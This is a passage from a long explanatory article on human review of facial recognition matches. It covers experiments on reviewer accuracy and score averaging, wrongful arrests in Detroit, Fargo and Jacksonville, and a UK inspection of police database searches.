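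Longer lists may make this worse. Carragher and Hancock cite an experiment by Heyer and colleagues (2018) in which both novices and professional reviewers made more errors as the number of candidates grew.

The software in the passport study is more than ten years old. In tests on police photographs, it put the right face in the top eight about 90% of the time. Newer software should do better, but it can also find closer lookalikes. The half-and-half mix of lists also differs from real passport work, where only one application in 400 is fraudulent, according to an estimate cited by White and colleagues. Police have no comparable figure for how often the culprit is on the list.

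Passport officers also make errors when they compare a photograph with a person standing in front of them rather than with a list of faces. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else. As a group they were no better than students at matching faces, though some individuals were very accurate.

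### Examiners and super-recognisers

The passport study's one encouraging result came from seven specialist examiners, who handle suspected fraud and got 69.1% of the lists right. They missed the applicant about as often as everyone else, but they were less likely to choose the wrong person, the error that matters most to an innocent suspect. The group was small, and it is unclear from the study whether training and feedback had made them good at the task or they had taken the job because they were already good at it.

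People with a natural ability to recognise faces can do at least as well as trained examiners. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (Towler, Dunn and colleagues, 2023) reports results from the same kind of list test, in which seven super-recognisers scored 76%, examiners 69% and students 46%. The difference between the super-recognisers and the examiners was not statistically significant. Even the super-recognisers got about one list in four wrong.

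A police force could use such a test to choose its reviewers. *Selecting police super-recognisers* (2023) describes a set that includes the passport lists and the 53 pairs of selfies and passport photographs that were hardest for algorithms to classify. Testing people on the software's difficult cases makes sense because that is where human help is most needed.

*Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) compared specialists with software on 20 difficult face pairs. It measured accuracy as the area under a curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen same-person pair gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen different-person pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

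| Who or what judged the pairs | Accuracy (AUC; median for people) |
|---|---|
| 57 forensic facial examiners | 0.93 |
| 30 facial reviewers, trained for quicker checks | 0.87 |
| 13 super-recognisers | 0.83 |
| 53 fingerprint examiners | 0.76 |
| 31 students | 0.68 |
| Algorithm from 2015 | 0.68 |
| Best algorithm from 2017 | 0.96 |

In two years, software went from the level of a typical student to slightly above that of a typical examiner. Time and equipment explain part of the gap between the face specialists and the students, because the specialists had up to three months and could use their usual tools, while the students took the test in one session. Job titles were an imperfect guide to ability, since each group of specialists included at least one person who scored below the typical student. Among the examiners, 35% beat the best algorithm.

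Specialists also have an advantage when part of the face is hidden. In *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage* (Noyes and colleagues, 2025), 61 examiners and 39 professional teams both outperformed untrained people on pairs of faces in which one was masked.

### Averaging a person and an algorithm

In the 2018 study, Phillips and colleagues also combined people's judgements with the software's. Each person rated a pair from −3 (surely different people) to +3 (surely the same person) without seeing the software's score. The researchers then converted the score to the same scale and took the average. A later paper gives the conversion as:

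ŝ = (*s* − *s*_min) / (*s*_max − *s*_min) × (*h*_max − *h*_min) + *h*_min

Here *s* is the score for the pair, *s*_min and *s*_max are the lowest and highest scores in the test, and *h*_min and *h*_max are the lowest and highest human ratings. For example, if the scores ran from 0.2 to 0.8, a pair scoring 0.7 would convert to +2. If an examiner rated the same pair −3, the average of the two would be −0.5, which leans towards "different people". If she were less sure and rated it −1, the average would be +0.5, which leans towards "same".

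Averaging one examiner with the best algorithm gave a median accuracy of 1.0, better than averaging two examiners. The typical combination therefore made no ranking errors, but the test had only 20 pairs, and it might make some on a longer test. Averaging an examiner with the 2015 algorithm did not improve accuracy.

The result of averaging also depends on how people use the scale. *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* (Hahn, Tang and colleagues, 2022) found that examiners used all seven points, while super-recognisers' ratings clustered at the confident ends. In a simple average, a person who nearly always answers −3 or +3 will outweigh the software more often than one who gives less certain ratings.

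In 2025, Phillips and colleagues worked out when averaging a person's judgments with the software's improves accuracy. They used 84 pairs judged by 73 people, including 27 examiners and 32 students, and software with an accuracy of 0.947. Averaging always helped when the person was more accurate than the software. It could also help when the person was less accurate, but only if their accuracy was at least about 0.855, which is 0.092 below the software's. Below that, most people made the result worse than the software's alone.

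Averaging two judgements cancels some of the errors when the judges make different ones, but a poor judge adds more error than averaging removes. In a simple model, the software's judgement of each pair has a random error with standard deviation *σ*, and the reviewer's has an independent error with standard deviation *kσ*. The average then has an error of *σ*√(1 + *k*²)/2, which is smaller than the software's only if *k* is below √3, or about 1.7. So the reviewer can be noticeably worse than the software and still help, but not if her errors are twice as large. The limit is lower if she and the software tend to be wrong about the same faces.

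When Phillips and colleagues averaged each person's answers with the software's, regardless of the person's ability, about a quarter of the combinations did worse than the software alone. The mean still rose from 0.947 to 0.962. It rose to 0.969 when they used the average only for people within the limit and the software's answers alone for everyone else.

Phillips and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 20 pairs from 2018. Including everyone gave a mean of 0.944, below the software's own 0.958, while selecting people raised it to 0.975. The limit was also twice as wide, at 0.188. An agency therefore could not copy either limit and would have to test its own staff with its own software. The researchers also chose each limit because it worked best on that particular test, so the gains from selecting people may be smaller on new faces.

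Better software makes the condition harder to meet. The algorithm in the main 2025 analysis dated from 2015. Carragher and Hancock ran a newer one on 168 pairs from the same face-matching test, and it got every pair right, so no reviewer could have improved on it. Their volunteers averaged about 75% unaided. Software is less accurate on blurred or partly hidden faces, and a good reviewer can add more there. But the Federation of American Scientists (2026) notes in *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* that accuracy on such images is also harder to measure. An agency might therefore struggle to tell which of its staff are good enough.

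### Can mandatory review make results worse?

If most people are less accurate than the software, requiring a person to review every match could lower accuracy. The Federation of American Scientists argues that having a person confirm the results is not enough, because the software is often more accurate than people and its errors occur in difficult cases, where people may be unable to correct them.

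Carragher and Hancock's experiments support the objection and suggest that difficulty is only part of the problem. In their last experiment, they gave volunteers a simulated system that was right 90.5% of the time and made its mistakes on the easiest pairs, which about nine in ten people or more had judged correctly on their own. The volunteers scored 83%, although the researchers had expected them to correct these obvious mistakes and score higher than the system. They also got the easy pairs wrong more often when the system did.

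One reply is that these volunteers were checking a finished answer. Each time they disagreed with it, they had to choose between the system's judgement and their own, with little idea which was better for that pair. In the averaging studies, people gave their ratings without knowing the software's answer, so it could not sway them, and their ratings were then combined with the software's using a formula. Carragher and Hancock suggest trying this, giving more weight to the person or the software, depending on which has the better record. They add that the operator would still need a way to flag an egregious error.

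Review can also serve purposes other than high overall accuracy. When a live camera raises an alert and the officer can only accept or reject it, she cannot create a new false match. She can remove false matches but will also reject some true ones, and a police force might reasonably accept that loss even if it lowers the total number of right answers. This reasoning does not apply to candidate lists, where a reviewer can create a false match by picking an innocent person whom the software had only ranked among the most similar.

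Averaging would be harder to use in a police search than in these studies. The test pairs had both high and low scores, but a search gives the reviewer only high-scoring pairs, and those scores are less useful for telling the right face from a lookalike. Averaging would also change who makes the decision. If a reviewer is fairly sure that two photographs show different men and rates them −2, the highest possible score from the software would still bring the average to +0.5. Unless the rules let the reviewer's rejection stand, the formula would produce a match that the only person to compare the faces had rejected.

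## Arrests in Detroit, Fargo and Jacksonville

The reviewer's choice of a face had no consequences for anyone in the experiments, but in an American police investigation it goes to a detective, who may ask a prosecutor and a judge for an arrest warrant. Any of them can stop the case. An arrest requires probable cause, meaning enough evidence to reasonably believe that the person committed the crime, and police policies commonly state that a face match does not provide it. But in Detroit, Fargo and the Jacksonville area, nobody stopped the case, and people went to jail because they resembled a photograph.

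Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion article, proposes testing such cases by removing the software's suggestion from the case file and asking what reliable evidence still connects the person to the crime. This works better than counting the people who agreed with the match, since they may all have been looking at the same resemblance.

### Detroit: a witness who had seen only the video

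In 2018, someone stole several watches from a Shinola store in Detroit, and police later arrested Robert Williams for the theft. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group that represented Williams, describes the investigation in *Williams v. City of Detroit*. Detroit officers sent a blurry still from the store's surveillance video to the Michigan State Police, who ran a face search. The search returned the photograph from Williams's expired driver's licence as a possible match.

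The officers put Williams's photograph in a lineup and showed it to a contractor who did loss-prevention work for Shinola. The contractor had not been in the store on the day of the theft and had seen the thief only in the same poor footage. A detective then applied for a warrant but left out information that would have shown the judge that neither the match nor the lineup was reliable. In January 2020, police arrested Williams outside his home in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. His was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest to result from a false face match.

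Without the match, nothing in the ACLU's account connects Williams to the theft. The contractor was a second reviewer who compared the same image used in the software search with a set of photographs that included the one the software had matched. Calling this person a witness made one comparison look like two pieces of evidence.

In *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), Detroit's police department told Michigan Public that its officers had only general policies on technology, identification and arrests to guide them at the time. The department said it had since written a policy specific to facial recognition that includes three independent sign-offs.

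### What Detroit now requires

Williams sued, and the city settled in June 2024 without admitting liability. It agreed to pay him $300,000, as White (2024) reports in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*. It also accepted new rules for its police, which are attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024).

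Detroit officers may now use face searches only to investigate homicides, robberies, sexual assaults, aggravated assaults and first-degree home invasions, which rules out shoplifting cases. An examiner must refuse a probe image of unsuitable quality, and a second examiner and a supervisor must also approve any likely match she finds. The paperwork must show the original probe, list everything about it that makes the result less reliable, and give the dates of the matched photograph and any others of the same person in the database. The dates are useful because there is reason to doubt a match if the software matched the probe to an old photograph of someone but not to a recent one.

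Before officers show anyone a photo lineup, a supervisor must confirm that there is independent, reliable evidence, other than a face match, that the suspect committed the crime. Only someone who saw the culprit in person may view the lineup, which would have ruled out the Shinola contractor. The officer presenting the photographs must not know which one shows the suspect, must show them one at a time, and must not mention that police used facial recognition.

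To arrest someone or ask for a warrant, officers need written approval from two commanding officers and independent evidence beyond a match and a lineup identification.

The requirement for more evidence probably protects people better than the sign-offs do. Detroit police say they added the three sign-offs after Williams's arrest. In February 2023, they arrested Porcha Woodruff after another false match and photo lineup, according to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in a Florida case. A supervisor who reviews a match usually sees the same two faces as the examiner and also knows what the examiner decided, which could sway the supervisor as it did the volunteers in Maryland.

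The new rules are still unclear in places. They list eyewitness testimony among the acceptable kinds of further evidence, without saying how it differs from a lineup identification. A witness who knew the culprit's name or remembered a tattoo would add new evidence, but one who only said that the suspect looked like the culprit would not. The rules also ban any "image derived from facial recognition" from a photo lineup. Read literally, this would still allow a lineup to include a different photograph of the person the search found, who would look just as much like the culprit in it.

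These rules are easier to enforce than an ordinary police policy. Breaking them is major misconduct, and the stated penalty is dismissal. The settlement also ordered an audit of arrests and warrants that followed face searches between February 2017 and August 2023, and prosecutors must be notified of any that lacked independent evidence. Until June 2028, the court can enforce the agreement and the police may not propose weakening the rules. After that, the rules will depend on the city's Board of Police Commissioners.

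### Why a lineup repeats the match

A lineup is a good test of a suspicion that isn't based on the suspect's appearance. If police suspect an innocent man because his phone was near the crime, he is no more likely to look like the culprit than the other five people in the lineup, so a witness who picks him does so by chance. But if police suspect him because of a face search, he is in the lineup because he looks like the culprit, and an honest witness with a fairly good memory may pick him because of the same resemblance that led the software to him.

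A witness's choice from a lineup can be much weaker evidence when facial recognition software found the suspect, as some invented figures show. Suppose a witness picks the culprit 60% of the time when the culprit is in a six-person lineup, and picks somebody 60% of the time when he is not. An innocent suspect found through phone records would be picked about 10% of the time, so a suspect found this way is six times as likely to be picked if he is guilty. An innocent suspect found by the software might look much more like the culprit than anyone else in the lineup, and be picked 50% of the time. A guilty suspect is then only 1.2 times as likely to be picked as an innocent one. If police thought guilt and innocence equally likely before the lineup, the witness's choice should raise the probability of guilt to 86% for the suspect found through phone records, but only to 55% for the one found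 by the software.

The ACLU adds that police choose the other people in a lineup, known as fillers, for their resemblance to the suspect. The fillers need not resemble the culprit as closely as the suspect does, so the suspect stands out more. Detroit's rules instead tell officers to choose fillers who fit the witness's description of the offender. This should help a little, but a description of age, height and hair narrows down the possible faces much less than a facial recognition search does. Using an officer who does not know which person is the suspect prevents hints, but the witness can still notice the suspect's resemblance to the culprit.

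In more than half of the 15 wrongful arrests that the ACLU had counted by July 2026, police showed a photo lineup to a witness who picked the innocent lookalike. Photo lineups, the usual way of checking an identification, have therefore repeatedly failed to catch a false match. These arrests can't be used to estimate how often witnesses make this mistake, because when a witness rejects the lookalike, the case often ends before an arrest.

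### Fargo: the photograph on a fake ID

In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and fake identification cards to take money from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. The separate police department in neighbouring West Fargo was investigating a similar fraud and had a licence for software from Clearview AI, whose database holds billions of photographs, many copied from the internet. As Gulf News recounts in *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*, a West Fargo investigator ran the photograph from one of the fake cards through the software, which returned a social media picture of Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee who says she had never been to North Dakota.

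West Fargo police did not seek charges against her. They told MPR News in a statement that their detectives lacked the evidence to charge anyone (*Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest*, 2026). They shared the match with Fargo police, who had asked for it for their own cases. The two departments made opposite decisions from the same lead, which shows that Fargo's detectives had a choice about how to act on it.

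Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, said that his detectives wrongly assumed West Fargo had also searched with surveillance photographs of the woman in the banks. The software had compared Lipps only with the picture on the fake card, which need not show the person carrying it. If the forger had used a real photograph of Lipps, the police would have identified the wrong woman even though the software had matched the face correctly.

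A Fargo detective compared the surveillance video with Lipps's social media accounts and driver's licence photograph, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma Jailed* (2026). The detective carried out this human review knowing whom the software had picked, much like the volunteers who saw "same person" beside a pair of faces. Lipps alleges that she and the woman in the footage plainly differed in build, facial features and tattoos. She has a neck tattoo, and says the other woman did not have one.

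Detective Lucas Heck then sought a warrant. Lipps alleges that police presented the match as a positive identification and did not disclose that nobody had independently verified it, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, which draws on a Fox News report. The state's attorney's office, which handles prosecutions, also reviewed the case. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* reports Lipps's account that there was no evidence against her apart from the match, as no bank witness had identified her and no record or transaction placed her in North Dakota.

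Lipps's lawyer, Eric Rice, says in A&E's *AI Sent an Innocent Grandma to Jail for 5 Months* (2026) that police should have shown the bank staff a photo lineup. A lineup might have worked better than usual in this case, because the software had picked Lipps for her likeness to the picture on the card. If that picture showed somebody other than the thief, a bank teller could well have rejected her. Nate Freed Wessler, an ACLU lawyer, told A&E that police also had the culprit's fingerprints and DNA, which don't depend on appearance.

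US marshals arrested Lipps on July 14, 2025, while she was babysitting. She wrote that she then spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail, though Gulf News reports that, according to court records, part of this time also involved unrelated probation violations. Lipps first appeared in court in North Dakota on October 31, but the detective did not learn that she was in custody there until December 5, according to the police timeline in FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case*. He needed her lawyer's permission to interview her and received it on December 19. Her lawyer had bank records supporting her claim that she was in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. A detective could have requested these records before seeking the warrant. The charges were dropped within days, and Lipps left jail on Christmas Eve.

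In March 2026, Zibolski issued a temporary directive with five requirements (Prairie Public, *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review*, 2026). Only the criminal investigation division may use facial recognition, and a unit commander must approve each case beforehand. State or federal bodies must run the search, detectives may not use another police department's system, and the commander must track every submission.

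The directive would have kept West Fargo's match out of the case, but its five requirements cover only who may search and how, not what evidence a detective needs before seeking a warrant. A state agency's search could also return a lookalike. Zibolski expected the commander's review to help, because a supervisor could suggest other steps before the case went to prosecutors. His successor, interim chief Travis Stefonowicz, told A&E that the department had since adopted a formal policy. West Fargo planned to keep using Clearview and lending it to other agencies, according to Biometric Update's *Fargo facial recognition saga sees police admit errors*.

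Fargo has not cleared Lipps. The court dismissed the charges, but prosecutors can bring them again, and Stefonowicz said they might if further investigation supported doing so. In September 2026, Lipps sued the city and Heck for $10 million. In December, the city asked a federal judge to dismiss the lawsuit, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

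### Jacksonville Beach: "a 93% match"

The fullest account of Robert Dillon's arrest is the amended complaint that the ACLU filed for him in July 2026. It gives only his side of the lawsuit, which no court has decided, and his lawyers have not yet confirmed some of their allegations about the search.

On November 2, 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. An officer later used his phone to photograph the surveillance footage on a computer screen. The lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, sent images to nearby agencies. The ACLU believes these were the officer's phone photographs rather than stills from the video file. Sergeant James Walters of the neighboring Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a face search and emailed O'Connell, who recorded in his notes "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon, a crab fisherman in Fort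 Myers, more than 300 miles away.

The figure of 93 was a similarity score, not a probability. The ACLU alleges that Walters did not explain this or say how many other faces the search had returned, what they scored or how poor the probe image was. O'Connell received only one name and its score, so he could not have reviewed the other candidates.

The ACLU describes a similar problem at the same sheriff's office in 2015. An analyst named Willie Allen Lynch as the likely culprit in a $50 purchase of crack cocaine and sent detectives his photograph and criminal history, although the software had rated the match as low confidence. She later testified that she did not understand how the algorithm worked, and detectives conceded that nobody had shown them the other candidates. Lynch maintained that the match was false.

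O'Connell phoned Dillon on the day he received the email. Dillon recalls O'Connell saying that he was looking at the mugshot and the footage and was convinced Dillon was the man in the footage. Dillon replied that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. O'Connell did not record the call in the case file.

In January 2024, another officer showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager, first one at a time, then all together. The manager wrote that she was "100% percent sure" of Dillon's. Unlike the contractor in Detroit, she had seen the culprit in person, and she knew him as a regular customer. Her mistake is more troubling because she seems to have been a better witness than most. No officer showed photographs to the girl.

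O'Connell did look for evidence other than facial resemblance. He searched local records, which showed no previous contact between Dillon and the Jacksonville Beach police. He also requested automatic number plate reader records, which showed neither of Dillon's vehicles anywhere in the county on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after. This did not prove that Dillon was elsewhere, since the readers do not cover every road and he could have travelled in another car, but neither check supported the match.

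Apart from the match and the lineup that followed from it, the evidence pointed away from Dillon. The culprit was a regular at a restaurant five or more hours' drive from Dillon's home. O'Connell left both facts out of his warrant application, along with the number plate search and the phone call. He included the 93% and wrote that the manager had picked the same man Walters had identified using facial recognition, which would have read to a judge like two separate identifications.

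Police also had a promising lead that did not involve a face. The man had collected his food without ordering at the counter, so he had probably ordered online or through an app, and McDonald's may have had his phone number, email address or payment details. The ACLU believes police never asked for them.

O'Connell had plenty of time. More than six months passed between the last entry in the file and the warrant request on July 31, 2024. A judge signed the warrant the next day, and a deputy arrested Dillon at home on August 26. He spent the night in jail and had to pledge the title to his truck to get bail. Prosecutors dropped the charges on October 24. If the ACLU's account is right, O'Connell made what Skitka calls a commission error.

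### Two more arrests in Jacksonville

Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* describes the case of Jalil Richardson. In April 2025, a man in Jacksonville bought a car from a stranger in a grocery store car park, then learned that it was stolen. Investigators at the sheriff's office ran a face search on surveillance footage, and the software flagged Richardson as an 85% match. He lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, where time cards showed that he was at work during the sale.

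The only other investigative step Reason could identify was a photo lineup, which investigators showed to the witness and his brother. Both chose from photographs that included the lookalike found by the software, so their agreement adds little evidence. Apart from the match and the lineup, there is no known evidence against Richardson, and his time cards are strong evidence in his favour. Police arrested him in March 2026. He spent 33 days in custody in North Carolina and 53 in Jacksonville, and told a local television station that he had lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

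The sheriff's office said in a statement that its detectives use every available resource and that it is "incorrect to assume that facial recognition was the deciding factor". This may be true in a narrow sense, because investigators may have sought the warrant only after the witnesses chose Richardson's photograph. But the match put him in the lineup. To show that the match did not matter, the office would have to point to other evidence that would have led detectives to a man in Charlotte.

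In another Jacksonville case, the software appears to have made no mistake. Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* recounts a local report about a man who sent two photographs to an undercover officer he believed was a 13-year-old girl. He had copied the pictures from a stranger's Facebook page. Police ran them through a face search, found the stranger and arrested him. After the stranger got bail, a court ordered him to live apart from his children, one of them a baby. Even a perfect algorithm and a perfect reviewer would have confirmed the match, because the pictures were of him. Police could have cleared him only by investigating who had used the dating account.

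### What "investigative lead only" leaves open

Under Jacksonville Beach's written policy, facial recognition results were "strictly investigative leads," and officers were to act on the agency's own determination of identity, "not solely" on the search. The ACLU points out that the policy included no instructions for making such a determination. An officer could reasonably think a lineup counted as one, and O'Connell may have believed he had followed the policy.

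New York's police department has a much more detailed rule. Under the NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026), updated in February, a trained investigator selects the probe and compares it with each face the software returns, looking at features such as ears, scars and hairline. Colleagues review any possible match, then a supervisor approves or rejects it. The report carries a notice that the match alone does not establish probable cause. The detective on the case must find corroborating evidence before making an arrest.

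This process is more careful than the one that produced Dillon's name. A detective would receive the probe and a written warning, whereas O'Connell seems to have received only a percentage. But the rules of use do not define corroborating evidence or specify whether a photo lineup counts. Unlike Detroit's rules, they also do not require independent evidence before a lineup.

The NYPD states that it has never arrested anyone "solely" because of facial recognition results. The ACLU lists Trevis Williams, arrested in New York in April 2025, among the people police wrongly arrested after a false match. Both can be true, because police who add a lineup to a match are no longer relying "solely" on the match. Most of the arrests described here would not be based "solely" on facial recognition either. Detroit closes this gap with a rule that a match and a lineup together are not enough for an arrest,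 and Indiana has a similar rule.

### Who answers for the arrest

Several agencies were involved in Dillon's arrest, and each says the decision was made elsewhere. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, on Florida's west coast, runs FACES, a face database that agencies across the state can search. Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest* gives the office's position, and the ACLU's complaint contains the other agencies' replies.

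| Who | Part in the arrest | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pinellas County Sheriff's Office | Runs a database that Jacksonville can search | Results are never "matches", and liability rests solely with an officer who treats one as probable cause |
| Jacksonville Sheriff's Office | Ran the search and reported 93% | The sheriff would "probably kick you out of my office" for offering a face match as probable cause |
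| Jacksonville Beach police | Investigated and requested the warrant | The State Attorney's Office alone decides whether to go ahead |
| Lee County deputy | Arrested Dillon at home | The investigation was "all Jacksonville" |

Pinellas has a good case against O'Connell. He swore to the warrant application and left out the number plates, the regular customer and Dillon's denial, all of which he knew about. If the allegations are true, it is fair to blame him for not rejecting the match, because he had the information he needed to do so, unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, whose control room did not show them what had gone wrong.

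The claim that O'Connell alone is liable is harder to accept. Pinellas insists that results are never matches, but O'Connell recorded that Walters had reported a 93% match, and that phrase went into the warrant application. Pinellas also says that its agreement with Jacksonville Beach required officers to take training before they used the system. O'Connell did not use the system but received the result from another agency, so a training requirement that covers only the people who run searches could miss the detective who acts on the results.

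The reply from Jacksonville Beach police is also weak, because although prosecutors and judges make their own decisions, they base them on what the police send. A judge who read about a 93% match and a confident witness could not know that the witness had called the culprit a regular, or that the accused man lived 300 miles away. Williams's lawyers made the same complaint about the Detroit detective. Having more people approve a warrant does little good if the investigating officer decides what they see.

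Dillon's lawsuit accuses O'Connell and Walters personally of causing an arrest without probable cause. It also makes claims against the city of Jacksonville Beach and the Jacksonville sheriff. For those claims, Dillon has to show that their own policies or customs led to the violation of his rights. The ACLU argues that they did, because neither agency adequately trained its staff, set standards for probe images or required a supervisor to check the result. The original complaint, the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), also named the Pinellas sheriff as a defendant. The amended complaint does not, and it no longer specifies which database returned Dillon's photograph.

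Outside court, there is little sign that anyone has been held responsible for the arrest. According to the ACLU, Jacksonville Beach police did not investigate the arrest or retrain their officers, and they promoted O'Connell to corporal less than six weeks after prosecutors dropped the charges.

Responsibility is just as divided in Fargo. Clearview told A&E that its software generates leads and does not make identifications. The West Fargo police ran the search but sought no charges. The Fargo police, who had not run it, sought charges against Lipps, and she is suing only Fargo and its detective. West Fargo's decision not to charge her is probably the strongest part of her case, because it shows what a more cautious department did with the same information.

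Private companies can also take part in the decisions that lead to an arrest. Ojo's *Facial recognition technology keeps making the same mistakes* describes the case of Kimberlee Williams, who lives in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland. A bank's investigator ran security footage through a face search and gave her name to Maryland police, who obtained warrants without checking whether she could have been there. She spent six months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges.

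### How many wrongful arrests are known

Published counts vary by source and date. Kimberlee Williams was the ACLU's fourteenth case when it published her story in April 2026, and its total had reached 15 by June. Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a group that works on police accountability, put the number at 16 or more in September, according to Attack of the Fanboy. In June, News4JAX (2026) attributed a count of more than two dozen since 2019 to Dillon's lawyers, but their amended complaint a month later gives 15, so the higher number may be a misunderstanding.

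Nobody has published how many American arrests follow a face search, so it is impossible to say whether 15 is a large or small share of them. The counts include only cases that became public, usually because the person sued or spoke to a reporter. Wessler thinks the true number is much higher, because police often do not tell judges or defence lawyers that they used the technology. A defendant who never learns about the search has no reason to ask for the probe, the score or the other candidates, and will probably blame the witness who picked the wrong photograph. Lynch knew about the search in his case but could not get enough information before his trial to challenge it.

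## British police searches of custody photographs

British police forces share a national database, the algorithm that searches it and a procedure for handling the results, whereas the police departments in Detroit, Fargo and Jacksonville Beach each had their own rules for face searches. In 2026, inspectors checked how well British officers were following the shared procedure.

An inquiry into the murders of two schoolgirls in Soham in 2002 recommended a way for police forces to see each other's intelligence. This led to the Police National Database (PND), which opened in 2011 and added face searching in 2013. The Home Office says that police can search about 19 million custody photographs, and that they run about 25,000 searches a month.

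### From investigator to operator and back

A search begins and ends with the investigator, who sends the probe to an operator licensed to use the PND. According to the College of Policing's *Retrospective facial recognition (RFR) to identify suspects of acquisitive crime*, officers in Cheshire can choose frames that show the face from different angles, crop them and enhance the image. This may help the software, but anyone who reviews the result needs to know about it, because some enhancements add detail that the camera never recorded. The civil liberties group Liberty says that some forces have searched with photofits, pictures made from a witness's description. A match to a photofit can establish only that somebody looks like what a witness remembers.

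If the operator accepts a face that the search returns, the investigator has to judge whether the operator was right and whether anything else connects the person to the crime. Under the Home Office's rule, police may use a search result as intelligence to guide their inquiries, but not as evidence to prove a case. Operators and investigators must always seek corroboration before they take any "operational or investigative decisions".

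To catch false matches, the procedure requires two people to review each match and police to look for other evidence. But like supervisors who sign off matches in Detroit, the investigator already knows that a colleague has accepted the match, so only the search for other evidence tests it against new information.

Operators do not always accept the top-ranked face. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* counted 4,006 searches of the PND and a separate database of child abuse images, of which only 81, about 2%, produced a match or a lead. This is a better record of rejecting faces than the passport officers had in the Australian experiment, although some of the Scottish searches may have returned no faces to reject. The count does not show how many of the 81 were correct.

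### What the inspectors found

His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS) inspects police forces in England and Wales. In November 2025, the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, commissioned it to look at retrospective searches. Inspectors visited the Metropolitan Police, British Transport Police, five forces outside London and the National Crime Agency in March and April 2026, according to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*. HMICFRS published its report in November 2026.

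Experienced investigators generally understood that they had to corroborate a match, but some less experienced ones did not know that a result was "intelligence rather than evidence". Inspectors found a small number of cases of officers relying too heavily on the software and taking inappropriate action. Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* adds that less experienced investigators are also more likely to ask for a search, so corroboration, the most important safeguard in the procedure, often depends on the officers least likely to know it is required.

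Most existing guidance and training is for operators. This is odd, because an operator can only pass a name to an investigator, who can have someone arrested.

An officer who thinks a match is evidence may not know the rule. Her mistake is not necessarily automation bias, since she may have examined the faces carefully. Training can correct ignorance of the rule, even if Parasuraman and Manzey are right that it cannot prevent automation bias.

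Kathryn Stone, the inspector who presented the findings, said in HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* that officers "no longer need to compare images manually". She presumably meant that officers no longer have to look through albums of mugshots, because she also said that decisions must remain subject to human judgement. But the procedure still requires two people to compare images manually, and her wording could easily mislead a new investigator.

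### Missing records

National rules require each force to audit 1% of its search records. LBC reports the National Police Chiefs' Council's figures on how many do:

| What the force did | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited more than 1% | 10 |
| Audited the correct number | 2 |
| Appointed no auditor | 7 |
| Had an auditor who could not access the PND | 2 |
| Sent an incomplete return or none | 22 |

These add up to the 43 forces in England and Wales, so 31 could not show that they had done the minimum. The minimum is also low. Police now make more than 300,000 search requests a year, and if auditors choose records at random, each bad match has a one in 100 chance of being selected.

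Forces also kept too little information about their searches, so they generally could not show that searching had improved their results. Two forces made more than 25,000 requests in the year to March 2026, while several made fewer than 1,000. An earlier HMICFRS report had urged police to search more. However, inspectors singled out West Yorkshire Police for its software for managing searches, which they thought was effective.

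Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against surveillance, concludes from the inspection that someone could become a suspect without any record of why. Poor records also make it hard to hold a reviewer responsible. If nobody noted which faces the operator saw, what she thought of them and what the investigator did next, a supervisor cannot later tell whether a mistake was due to carelessness.

### Recommendations on training and supervision

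HMICFRS made 16 recommendations, several of which concern the people involved. By the end of June 2027, it wants the College of Policing to review training for PND users and add guidance on face searches to the national training for investigators, and it wants every force to have a policy. By the end of 2027, police chiefs should set out what information forces must collect about their searches, and the new national search service should be running with mandatory training. The government had already promised a law on police facial recognition and an independent oversight body.

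Teaching investigators is probably the most useful of these measures, because it fills a gap that inspectors found. Better records would also help, since a force could use them to find out how often its operators are wrong. HMICFRS groups the recommendations under five themes, which are governance, national standards, consistency, supervision and training. None is specifically about what operators see on their screens, such as whether the faces appear in order of similarity, though the experiments suggest that some of the bias comes from this.

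### The survey of database users

The Home Office published a survey of PND users alongside the inspection. Nearly two-thirds of respondents could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year, Biometric Update reports. A face match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but about a third wrongly thought it did or were unsure.

The inspectors were worried about investigators, but these people were users of the database, so the confusion extends to the group with the most training. The Home Office says that all PND users receive training from the College of Policing, but that could be true even if some trained years ago and have had no refresher since.

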